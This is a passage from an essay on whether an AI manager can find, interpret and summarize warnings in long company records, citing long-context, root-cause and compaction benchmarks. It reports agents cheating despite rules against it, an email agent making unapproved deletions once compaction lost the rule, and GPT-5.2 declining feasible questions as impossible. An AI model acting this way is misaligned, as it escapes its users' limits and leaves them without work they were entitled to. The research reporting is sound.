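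Models have become very good at finding specific facts in long inputs, but they are less reliable at computing totals. A good score on either task is weak evidence that a model will notice a detail like the wet floor.

### Finding a named fact

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came at the start or end of the input, and worse when it was in the middle. In the worst cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than it did with no documents.

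Developers then adopted a simpler test called needle in a haystack. A tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for it. By 2025 leading models had nearly perfect scores, and many people concluded that long inputs were no longer a problem. *Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, disputed this. It tested 18 models, including leading ones of that year such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and in every experiment they became less reliable as the input grew. Hiding the sentence in 11 different positions made no notable difference, however, so the weakness in the middle had largely gone from this task.

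The three researchers work for Chroma, whose software retrieves selected passages for models to read, so they had a commercial reason to find fault with long prompts. They published their code, which lets others check the results.

Two harder tests have since become common. In OpenAI's version of MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), a long conversation contains two, four or eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the second poem on a given topic. The wrong poems look just like the right one, so the model must track their order as well as their subject.

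In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links in a network whose points are named with random codes. For a "parents" question, the model lists every point that links to a given point. For a breadth-first search, it starts at a given point and follows the links outward, so the results of each step determine what it must look for next.

GraphWalks results are F1 scores. If P is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and R is the share of the correct answers that it gave, then

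F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that lists eight of ten correct points and no wrong ones scores 89%.

Agentpedia relays GraphWalks results from the system card, or testing report, that Anthropic (2026) published in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. With a million tokens of links, Mythos 5 scored 97.5% on parents questions, which require only looking up links, but 79.4% on breadth-first search, which requires a chain of lookups.

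Models that accept the same amount of text can also differ a good deal in how well they use it, which a buyer comparing only window sizes would miss. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 scored 68.1% on breadth-first search at a million tokens, 11 points below Mythos 5. At 256,000 tokens the gap was only five points, with Opus 4.8 at 85.9% and Mythos 5 at 91.1%.

Anthropic has released newer models since June, and they may do better. GraphWalks is also artificial, because a short program could follow the links without mistakes. It is harder to write a program that follows a chain of facts through prose. For example, one note might record that a fitter replaced a seal, a delivery record might show which batch the seal came from, and an email might show that another site had sent that batch back.

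### Getting a total right

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) point out in *OOLONG* that most tests of long inputs depend on a small part of the text and treat the rest as noise. They built Oolong to test models on questions that depend on nearly all of the text.

Oolong-synth, one half of the benchmark, uses short texts from existing collections, such as phone messages, news headlines and app reviews. Each text comes with a date and a user number. The model has to sort the texts into categories and answer a question about the whole set, such as how many messages are spam, which user sent the most spam, or whether spam was more common before a given date than after it. There are 400 test questions at each input length, and an input of 128,000 tokens can hold over 2,000 phone messages.

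Sorting a single message is easy. Bertsch and colleagues removed the texts that two modest models both put in the wrong category, which came to less than 1% of every collection. Scores still fell steeply as the number of texts grew:

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
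| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

All five models came out in 2025, and their successors would probably score higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both accept about a million tokens, but their scores differ by 37 points on inputs an eighth of that length.

The scoring rule exaggerates the decline. When the answer is a number, a model that is off by k earns

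0.75^k

of the marks. If an input contains 100 spam messages and the model answers 99, it gets 75%. If a longer input contains 1,000 and the model answers 990, it gets about 6%, although it has made the same 1% error. A manager who wanted to know roughly how much spam there was would be happy with either answer. The rule does not affect questions such as which category is the most common, where an answer is simply right or wrong.

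Bertsch and colleagues tested whether models get totals wrong because they misjudge individual texts or because they lose track while combining them. They gave four models the same inputs with the correct category printed beside each text. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger for longer inputs, so combining was the main difficulty.

This is good news for an AI manager that can run code, since programs are good at adding up categories. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a system could have a model label each message in a separate call and then count the labels with ordinary code. But they argue that real users seldom divide up their requests this way, and tend to upload a large file and ask a question about it.

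Some records are also hard to divide into separate events. The other half of the benchmark, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the cast play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand. A typical question is how many rolls there were in an episode. The players may discuss a single spell for many turns, return to it an hour later or decide it never happened, so a count of mentions would be wrong. Transcripts of company meetings have the same problem, because people bring up one fault at several meetings under different names.

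On these transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.7 with one episode (about 55,000 tokens) to 54.1 with three, and GPT-5's fell from 58.7 to 36.5. Explaining the game's spells or dice rolls to GPT-5, where a question called for it, raised its one-episode score by only 3.5 points, so ignorance of the game was not the models' main difficulty.

Bertsch and colleagues also let GPT-5 search the transcripts by keyword and run code, for up to five steps, instead of reading them in full. It scored 16 points lower than with full reading on one episode and 18 points lower on two. This supports the bandwidth argument, because reading everything gave better answers than choosing what to read. But five steps of keyword search is a weak method by current standards, and a better search agent might close the gap.

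### Running out of room, and refusing

Many of the low scores come from models that gave no answer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers limit how much they can write. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that limit without answering on 64% of Oolong-synth questions, even though the input took up only a quarter of its window. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45% of questions at that length but only 11.8% at 512,000 tokens, and Bertsch and colleagues could not identify why.

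DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than random guessing on Oolong-synth for the same reason. It apparently labeled every text before picking out the relevant ones, and it ran out of room. In a sample of 2,400 of its attempts, 56% contained no answer, and 27% contained reasoning about whether the task was possible.

More reasoning did not reliably help. A higher reasoning setting improved GPT-5-nano's results only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens. Among inputs of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong more often when it reasoned for longer, perhaps because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

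GPT-5.2, by contrast, often described the task as impossible and declined to try. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right. Its predecessor, GPT-5, attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Of all the questions, GPT-5.2 answered about 17% correctly and GPT-5 about 37%.

But a manager might reasonably prefer GPT-5.2, because it gave wrong answers to only about 15% of all the questions, compared with nearly half for GPT-5. A manager who gets no total knows to count another way, but one who gets a wrong total may not notice the error.

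### Weak signals among similar entries

Even when a question names its target, the target can be much harder to find if it has low salience, meaning that it doesn't stand out from the text around it. The note about the wet floor by pump four has low salience for a manager who asks which equipment is close to failing, because it doesn't contain "equipment" or "failing" and dozens of other notes mention wet floors after cleaning.

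The attention mechanism gives a rough idea of why length makes this worse. As a model processes a question, it scores each earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose one relevant token scores s, and n irrelevant tokens all score zero. The weight on the relevant token is then

e^s / (e^s + n).

For example, one note might repeat the words of the question and score 12, while another answers it in different words and scores 10. Placed on its own among 10,000 irrelevant tokens, the first note would get 94% of the weight and the second would get 69%. Among a million, they would get 14% and 2%. An indirect warning that is easy to spot in a short document can therefore be hard to spot in a long one.

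This account is greatly simplified. Real models repeat the process in many layers, where even a small weight may be enough. Training can also teach them to score irrelevant text well below zero. Still, the account fits what Hong and colleagues found when they varied how closely an answer matched its question.

The researchers asked what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been, and wrote eight versions of the sentence containing the answer, which varied in how similar they were to the question in meaning and wording. They measured this similarity with five embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar numbers. They did the same with a question about search software.

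In short inputs, the better models found even the distant answers, so they could make the connection. As Hong and colleagues added more irrelevant text, accuracy fell faster for the distant answers than for the close ones. The questions and answers stayed the same, so the extra text must have caused the decline.

Hong and colleagues also describe NoLiMa, an earlier test in which the question and the answer share almost no words. A model might have to identify which character has been to Helsinki when the only clue is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Models did much worse on such questions than on ordinary needle tests. But 72% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, such as the museum's location, so some failures may come from gaps in that knowledge. Much of what a manager reads also requires outside knowledge. For example, a note that a technician has "bridged out the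 high-level switch" is alarming only to a reader who knows that the switch prevents an overflow.

Models also make more mistakes when the input contains passages that resemble the correct answer. In one experiment by Hong and colleagues, the correct answer was that a college classmate had recommended writing every week. The researchers added distractors, such as a sentence in which a college professor recommended writing every day. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Distractors did more damage to accuracy in longer inputs. When they were unsure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer. GPT models more often chose a distractor and stated it confidently.

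A company's records are full of distractors. To find the last relief valve test at site seven, a model has to distinguish it from tests at nine other sites, tests that staff planned and then cancelled, and tests of a different valve at site seven.

Planted facts can also be easier to find than real ones because they look out of place. When Hong and colleagues hid sentences in a collection of essays, models found sentences about search software more often than sentences about writing, which was one of the essays' themes. The results hardly differed in a collection of research papers, and two collections are too few to establish a rule. But a real warning in a shift note is usually written in the same style as the other notes, so a test that hides an odd sentence among essays may overstate how well a model would find real warnings.

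Missing items are the least salient of all. AbsenceBench, which Hong and colleagues also mention, tests whether models can recognise that a piece of text is missing, and performance on this task also gets worse as inputs get longer. An AI manager faces the same task whenever a site stops sending a weekly inspection report. There are no words to match, so the model has to check the records against what they should contain.

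### Noticing what nobody asked about

In nearly all of these tests, the prompt specifies what to look for. The question "Is any pump leaking?" makes wet floors relevant. A request to summarize the month's notes gives no such hint, so the model has to pick out one remark about a wet floor as worth including.

A fair test of this would hide a serious but mildly worded item in a long set of ordinary notes, give the model a routine task, and record how often its report mentions the item. The test would also need sets of notes with nothing serious in them, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

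False alarms matter because serious items are rare. Suppose a company produces 100,000 notes a month, of which ten need action. A model that flags 90% of those ten and 1% of the others will produce nine correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones. For half of the warnings to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about one ordinary note in 11,000. The many alarms at Three Mile Island did little to help the operators find the open valve.

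Smyth and colleagues gave AI agents file reviews that come fairly close to a test of noticing. Agents in the code audit knew to look for security faults, but not which ones were there or where to find them. Even the agents that covered every file missed about a third of the planted faults, though some of the missed faults may have been in passages they never opened. The agents also had far more guidance than a manager who reads general correspondence for signs of trouble.

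A company can ask a model the same list of questions about every batch of notes, such as "Is anything leaking?" and "Has anyone skipped a test?", so that it relies less on the model to notice problems unprompted. Caching makes it affordable to ask many questions about the same month of notes.

The list would help only with dangers someone had thought of. At the Moerdijk plant, nobody would have asked whether the warming liquid was reacting with the catalyst, because everyone believed it couldn't. The company could add an open question, such as "What in these notes would worry an experienced engineer?" The result would then depend on how well the model judges what is important, which MRCR and GraphWalks do not measure.

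A note's importance is also hard to judge in isolation. The wet floor may matter because the same pump failed last year, or because the fitter wrote "again" and two earlier notes from other shifts also mention it. None of these notes looks serious until the model connects them, which it has to do without being told to.

### Whether newer models will solve this

One reply is that these defects are temporary, and for finding information, the record since 2023 supports this. By 2025, models no longer did worse on simple tests when the information was in the middle of the input, and in June 2026 Mythos 5 scored almost perfectly on parents questions with a million tokens. Models have also quickly improved at working out totals. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score on Oolong-synth was about two and a half times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released earlier the same year.

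Models can also now sustain very long projects. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, with the help of its own notes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 measures long-context ability with ProgramBench. In this test, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic considers the tasks close to practical uses of long inputs, and some runs filled the whole million-token window. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

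In both kinds of work, an agent can discover what it has missed. If it overlooks a line in the documentation, it can run the original program and see that its own version behaves differently. A proof checker rejects a proof that lacks a step. An AI manager that overlooks the wet floor gets no error message and may not find out until the pump fails.

Other problems have shrunk but remain. As inputs grew from 256,000 to a million tokens, Opus 4.8 lost about 18 points on breadth-first search and Mythos 5 lost about 12. Newer models are not always better. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, but its refusals left it far behind GPT-5 on Oolong-synth. Its retrieval score therefore didn't predict how poorly it would do on totals.

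Models will probably keep getting better at finding facts and computing totals, and code can already do most of the counting once a model has labelled the records. They should also get better at noticing problems they weren't asked about, since a model that understands pumps better is more likely to recognize a wet floor as a warning sign. But retrieval scores don't measure this improvement, because the test questions specify what to find. A company could measure it by planting a few realistic warnings in copies of its own records and counting how many its AI manager reports without a prompt.

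An AI manager that caught only half of remarks like the fitter's would still be a large improvement, because a chief executive who sees one word in every thousand that first-line managers read would almost never come across them. But a month without warnings from the model would not prove that nothing was wrong, just as a lack of reported incidents doesn't prove that a site is safe.

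## Working out what raw records mean

An AI manager that notices the fitter's remark about the wet floor still has to work out what it means. The water could come from a leaking pump, a blocked drain or a cleaner's bucket, and each calls for a different response. The closest tests of this skill are in software operations, where researchers have examined whether AI agents can find the cause of a failure from telemetry.

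### How a failure spreads

A large website consists of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests. When one service fails, those that depend on it slow down or fail too. The engineer on call usually hears about the last effect in the chain, such as customers being unable to pay, and has to find the component that caused it, a task called root cause analysis. Engineers do this using telemetry, including traces that follow a single request from one service to the next.

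The component with the most alarming readings is often not the cause of a failure. Suppose a checkout service makes 20 database queries for each order, one after another, and times out after one second. A query normally takes 10 milliseconds, so the queries for an order take 200 milliseconds. A database fault then slows each query to 60 milliseconds, so an order needs 1,200 milliseconds and every checkout fails. Anyone who looks for the biggest change will wrongly blame checkout, because its failure rate has gone from zero to 100%, while each query is only 50 milliseconds slower and the database has reported no errors.

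### Three tests of diagnosis

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market, along with 68 GB of telemetry. For each question, the model gets a half-hour period and must identify the faulty component, when the fault began, its cause, or some combination of these. The model chooses components and causes from a list, and gets credit only if every part of its answer is right.

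The set originally had 412 failures. Three engineers removed nearly a fifth of them because the telemetry was missing, showed no cause, or pointed to a different cause from the recorded one. The answer to every remaining failure is therefore in the records, which an AI manager could not count on.

The best result at release was 11.3%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet working as an agent that wrote and ran code to search the data. No model solved a question that asked for all three facts. When Anthropic later ran the same agent program with newer models, Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.9%, Opus 4.5 scored 26.9%, and Opus 4.6, from early 2026, scored 34.9%. Anthropic considers the test simplified, with little coverage of long chains of dependent services.

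Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests AI agents on 59 incidents in systems that run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. The agent investigates a saved snapshot of the system in up to 100 turns, then lists the components it thinks caused the incident. If the list omits any true cause, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of listed components that are true causes.

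Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 47%. By late November the best score was 56.2%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. These scores may understate how often the models find the cause. An agent that always found it but also named one component that wasn't at fault would score only 50%, though an engineer might be quite satisfied with a list of two candidates.

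Longer investigations were no more accurate. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms, or the tool the testers had used to create the fault, to their lists. These figures compare different models, so they don't show that any one model would do better by stopping sooner. In the OpenRCA experiments, models generally did better when they took more than ten steps.

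The third test, ORCA-Bench, uses the online shop whose telemetry would cost $50,000 to read once with Opus 5.5. Gong and colleagues gave five models 1,079 tasks, including some with several overlapping faults and some with none. At medium difficulty, the best model found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with a report as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best model did so in 10%. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of investigations.

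The 10% figure is probably the most relevant to an AI manager, which would often start with only a general sign of trouble. But Traversal, which produced the benchmark with Columbia University and Cornell Tech, sells AI diagnosis tools, so it benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate without specialised tools.

Traversal argues that the models would do even worse in real companies, whose systems are larger and change constantly. But it also points out that the agents began each task with no knowledge of the shop's history. A company could give its own agent years of past incidents to consult, which could help it do better.

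### Stopping at the symptom

Gong and colleagues found that agents often settled on the most visible symptom instead of tracing it back to its origin. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, measured how often this happens in a different system, where ordinary code scans OpenRCA's telemetry for abnormal readings and passes them to a model. They examined the incidents with a single fault that the system got wrong:

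- In 35%, the model blamed a component with a stronger abnormality than the true cause.
- In 22.5%, the true component never appeared in the evidence that the code had extracted.
- In 21%, the model chose the wrong reason.
- In 14%, it misjudged how the fault had spread.

So in most of these failures, the model already had evidence about the right component. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes similar behaviour, in which agents retrieved useful evidence and then misread it or gave it too little weight. Some confirmed that the connections between services were working but did not check the gateway or the configuration.

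Models also make these mistakes when they have very little to read. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gave six models ready-made alerts and a map of the system, so that they did not have to search raw telemetry. It still found 16 common kinds of reasoning failure across 48,000 runs.

Telling a model to choose the component that showed trouble first can make its diagnoses worse, even though a cause comes before its effects. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested a GPT-5.2 agent that followed a five-step procedure containing a rule like this. When they deleted the rule, the agent solved 19 of 78 incidents in one part of OpenRCA instead of 11, and its median error in estimating when the fault began fell from 700 seconds to 34.

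Gopal and Krishnan suspect that readings at the start of a half-hour period were often still abnormal because of the previous fault, so the agent mistook the end of one incident for the beginning of the next. They ran this comparison only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if they are right, the agent needed to know what had happened just before its data began.

### Knowing how the system is built

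To trace a symptom to its cause, a reader has to know which parts of a system depend on which. Telemetry may not contain enough of this information. When Gong and colleagues withheld the shop's source code from the models, every model's accuracy fell, by 9 to 16 percentage points. In the checkout example, the source code would show the 20 consecutive queries and the one-second limit, which together explain how a small delay can stop every order.

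Configuration files, which describe how a system is set up, can matter just as much. In one ITBench-AA incident, the alerts, traces and logs narrowed the problem to traffic reaching the shop's front end, the part that customers see. The agent found the cause, a network rule that blocked this traffic, in the configuration files.

In OpenRCA's telecom system, for example, Wang and colleagues found that a fault in a machine sometimes left little or no trace in the machine's own measurements and appeared only as slowness in the programs running on it. To recognise this pattern, a reader has to know which programs share a machine. Wang and colleagues' system grouped the slow programs by machine, using a list of where each one ran. Without this step, the share of telecom failures it solved fell from 62.7% to 25.4%. At the bank and the online market, however, no single part of the system changed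 the share by more than about four percentage points.

Experience of how a particular system fails also helps. Gopal and Krishnan gave a model the correct answers to past failures in one installation of the online market and had it write rules for telling faults apart. On a second installation with the same layout, these rules raised the share of failures solved from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules that the model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements raised it to 19.2%. The difference between the two sets of rules narrowly missed statistical significance, but it suggests that general knowledge of software helped less than experience of this system.

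*Diviner* (2026) reports a similar result from a diagnosis agent for large-scale infrastructure. Experts wrote checks based on one type of incident and refined them after each new case. After several rounds, the agent could find the source of such incidents within minutes.

Most companies would find it harder to supply this kind of knowledge about their staff than about their software, because an organisation chart doesn't determine what people do in the way source code determines what a program does. The chart may show that two fitters report to the same supervisor, but not that only one of them knows how to restart pump four. Dorsey and Botha's world model of a company would need many such facts.

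A manager's summary can contain knowledge that the raw records lack. If an engineer writes that checkout is failing because the database is slow, the report leaves out thousands of log lines but adds a diagnosis based on knowing how the two services work together. The data processing inequality does not apply to such a report, because the engineer used knowledge from outside the logs. A company that replaced these reports with raw telemetry would have to supply that knowledge another way.

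### Raw data compared with condensed data

If limited reading were the main problem, a model should do better with access to raw data than with a condensed version. Three studies using OpenRCA's 335 failures allow a partial comparison. The table shows the percentage of failures each model solved completely.

| Model | Tested by | Searches raw data with code | Reads a hand-picked sample | Works from readings that a program flagged |
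|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Xu and colleagues | 11.3 | 5.4 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Xu and colleagues | 2.7 | 7.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Gopal and Krishnan | 22.1 | – | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Wang and colleagues | 13.1 | 14.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Wang and colleagues | 13.4 | 15.2 | 40.6 |

For the hand-picked sample, engineers chose the 53 most useful types of measurement out of 1,263, and the researchers kept one reading a minute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the raw data than with this sample, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, apparently because it rarely corrected mistakes in its own code. The two newer models in Wang and colleagues' study did about equally well with both.

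Flagged readings gave more varied results. They made little difference to GPT-5.2, which solved 79 failures with them and 74 with the raw data. In Wang and colleagues' study, they roughly tripled the model's score and cut its token use by a factor of 15 to 26.

That is a large gain, but besides condensing the data, Wang and colleagues gave their system a hand-written description of each company's software and a set of specialised tools. The model could still look up individual measurements and sample log lines, so it did not rely on a summary alone. The choice of model also matters a great deal. With the same raw-data agent, Opus 4.6 scored 34.9%, while DeepSeek and Qwen scored about 13%.

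The results suggest that shrinking the data helps little by itself, but that condensing it using knowledge of the system can help a lot. Gopal and Krishnan's agent improved substantially only after they added rules about faults or removed the misleading procedure.

Condensing the data also left out useful evidence. Wang and colleagues' program was poor at detecting network faults in the online market. In 89.6% of the network faults that the system failed to diagnose there, the extracted evidence didn't include the component at fault. The model couldn't search the raw files for it, whereas an agent with full access could.

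None of these studies compares raw records with the written reports that people send to executives. Their condensed data came from programs that had just scanned all the telemetry for the relevant half-hour. A monthly report covers much more activity in far fewer words, and its writer may have reasons to slant it. The studies therefore don't show that an AI manager would do better with ordinary management summaries than with raw records.

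They don't test reading all the data either. Half an hour of OpenRCA telemetry comes to about 2 GB, or roughly 500 million tokens, so the agents with raw access had to choose what to search for. A model that read everything might do better, as GPT-5 did when it read whole game transcripts instead of searching them.

Most of the results also come from models that are no longer among the strongest. The best OpenRCA score with the original agent tripled in about a year, and further gains seem likely. Still, progress may be uneven. GPT-6 Astra is not among the top three models in Artificial Analysis's tests on ITBench-AA. It averaged 12.9 turns, the fewest of any model, so it may have stopped too early.

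Some questions may also have no clear answer in the data. Wang and colleagues tested two models. Of the failures that at least one model got wrong, both got 81% to 87% wrong, depending on the company. These shared errors included confusing closely related faults, such as delayed and lost network traffic. Even a stronger model might need another measurement to tell such faults apart.

### An AI chief executive for an AI shopkeeper

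Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the shop experiment, run with the company Andon Labs, in which one AI agent supervised another. The shopkeeper, Claudius, had to report to a chief executive called Seymour Cash over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Seymour set targets and approved financial decisions. The trial shows how a supervisor can misjudge what it is told. It can't show whether access to raw data would have made Seymour a better manager, because the account doesn't specify whether Seymour could read the shop's sales records.

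After Seymour's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. A report that counted only these would have made Seymour look successful. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and these gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

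The shop did begin to make money, though Anthropic suspects this may have happened in spite of Seymour. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

In another case, an employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and Seymour called the idea brilliant. Then another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Seymour knew what the employee was proposing, so reading more of the shop's records would not have helped.

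Anthropic notes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Dwarkesh Patel's plan to staff a firm with copies of one AI has the same drawback, because a supervisor that interprets a record the same way the worker did is unlikely to catch the worker's mistake. A company could reduce this risk by using a different model as the supervisor, although even models from different developers can make the same errors.

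The shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, which are far weaker than today's models. Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses to run, including a café and a shop in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that in each business, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Newer models are more likely to know the law on onions, but a lead agent that shares a model with its subagents could still miss the same things they do.

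## The summaries AI managers make for themselves

An AI manager that no longer depends on people's reports still can't read all of a company's records at once. A context window of a million tokens holds about 41 seconds of the test shop's telemetry, so the manager has to work from something shorter that it or other AI agents produce. It can summarize what it has read and continue from the summary, search the records for relevant passages, send subagents to read parts and report back, or write a program that calls a model on each piece and combines the answers.

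### Compaction

Agents that work for hours usually rely on compaction. An agent's instructions, commands and results pile up in its context window. When the window is nearly full, the software that runs the agent has the model summarize the work so far, deletes the history and restarts the model with the summary. This can happen dozens of times in a long job.

Summaries grow much more slowly than the text they replace. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize texts of different lengths. The longest text, at about 98,000 tokens, was 48 times as long as the shortest, but its summary, at about 3,000 tokens, was only three times as long as the shortest text's summary. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one barely changed the length. Repeated requests to summarize the same text produced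 summaries that differed in length and content, generally more so for longer texts. The best current models are more capable than these four and may follow requests for detail better.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about a thirty-seventh as long, then asked it about 20 of them. Claude answered eight correctly and, instead of making up answers for the other twelve, said it no longer had those facts.

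Even so, compaction often does little harm to an agent's work. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, such as fixing software and answering questions from many encyclopedia articles. The models had to compact whenever their history reached a set size, between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Their accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history. In one set of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 82.4% of the problems when it compacted after every action and 84.4% when it kept its full history.

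Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest why. In most tests the goal never changes, and the agent's progress sits in files that it can read again. Limits on how the agent may work often exist only in the conversation. One set of tasks in their study came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, although the software had explicitly asked the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. (Agents that cheated had begun before their first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain the cheating.)

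The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but more than a third of those about how to work or what to leave alone. The prompts used to generate summaries may contribute to this pattern. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 such prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most request decisions and next steps.

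In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent tidying an email inbox needed the user's approval before deleting anything. It made unauthorised deletions in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule. Restating the rule reduced the number to 13. An AI manager could likewise carry forward an instruction to cut overtime at site seven but lose the condition that it must not shorten the safety checks.

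### Summaries of summaries

In a long job, the model writes each new summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since, so once a fact drops out, nothing restores it. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) measured 36.8% retention after three rounds of compaction. If every round kept the same share, that share would be about 72%, well below the 95% per handover in the earlier reporting-chain example. Facts can also disappear all at once. In one set of runs in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the ten facts being tested, and the other two contained all ten.

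*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates the harm of summarizing once from the harm of doing it repeatedly. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents play a game in turn, and each leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters. All the rules fit in a note that long, and models that receive a complete note score at least 4.6 out of 5 on average. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score over the last four of eight rounds, in the ten games where handing over by note lowered its score most.

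| What the player has from earlier rounds | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note whose writer saw only the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length whose writer saw the record of every round so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| Its own experience of playing them | 4.24 |

Changing the player did not lower the score. Condensing the full record into 300 characters lowered it by about 0.8 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.8. Going back to the full record for each note recovered 70% of the loss for this model, 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect was smaller across all 56 games, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.77 with ordinary notes, 4.16 with notes written from the full record and 4.41 from its own experience.

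Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions made little difference. Longer notes did help, and Liu thinks this is because they had room for raw observations. When a rule takes several rounds to work out, players at first see only puzzling events. No single player can tell that these events matter, so nobody writes them down, and the next player can't combine them with its own observations.

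Suppose three shifts in a row find water by pump four. If an AI manager updates a running summary every night, it may judge each puddle too minor to include, and the summary will never show that there were three. If it instead rewrote the summary from the month's notes, it would see all three reports together.

*ConCise* (2026) proposes a less resource-intensive remedy, adding each new conclusion to a list and never rewriting the earlier ones. This protects conclusions from repeated summarizing, though the list keeps growing. It would not preserve the information about the puddles, because nobody had drawn a conclusion from them.

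### Searching the originals

A company can avoid permanently losing information by keeping the full record outside the AI manager's context window. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) distinguishes reversible compaction, where the system can go back to raw copies, from irreversible compaction, where it can't. A reversible summary still leaves out details, but the manager can look them up when it needs them.

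An agent usually looks up information by retrieval. It writes a query, software returns the matching passages, and the agent reads them and either answers or searches again. It never sees the passages that don't match.

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tested compaction with and without a searchable copy of everything the agent had seen. The tests used a small model with a context window of about 33,000 tokens, trained separately for each method. The model read up to 968,000 tokens of records and received the questions only afterwards. On questions about service logs, such as how many entries met certain conditions, it scored 95.3% with the searchable copy and 6.6% with summaries alone.

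This is the strongest result in favour of keeping raw records, because the model could not predict which details it would need to save. The advantage almost disappeared on another set of questions, many of them about causes and changes in what other agents had done. The searchable copy scored 46.1% on these and summaries scored 45.2%, because the summaries contained most of the information needed.

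Access to the originals can also fail to improve performance. When Salle and colleagues saved each agent's full history to a file before compaction, none of the models did better, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing research papers, scoring about 24% instead of 38%.

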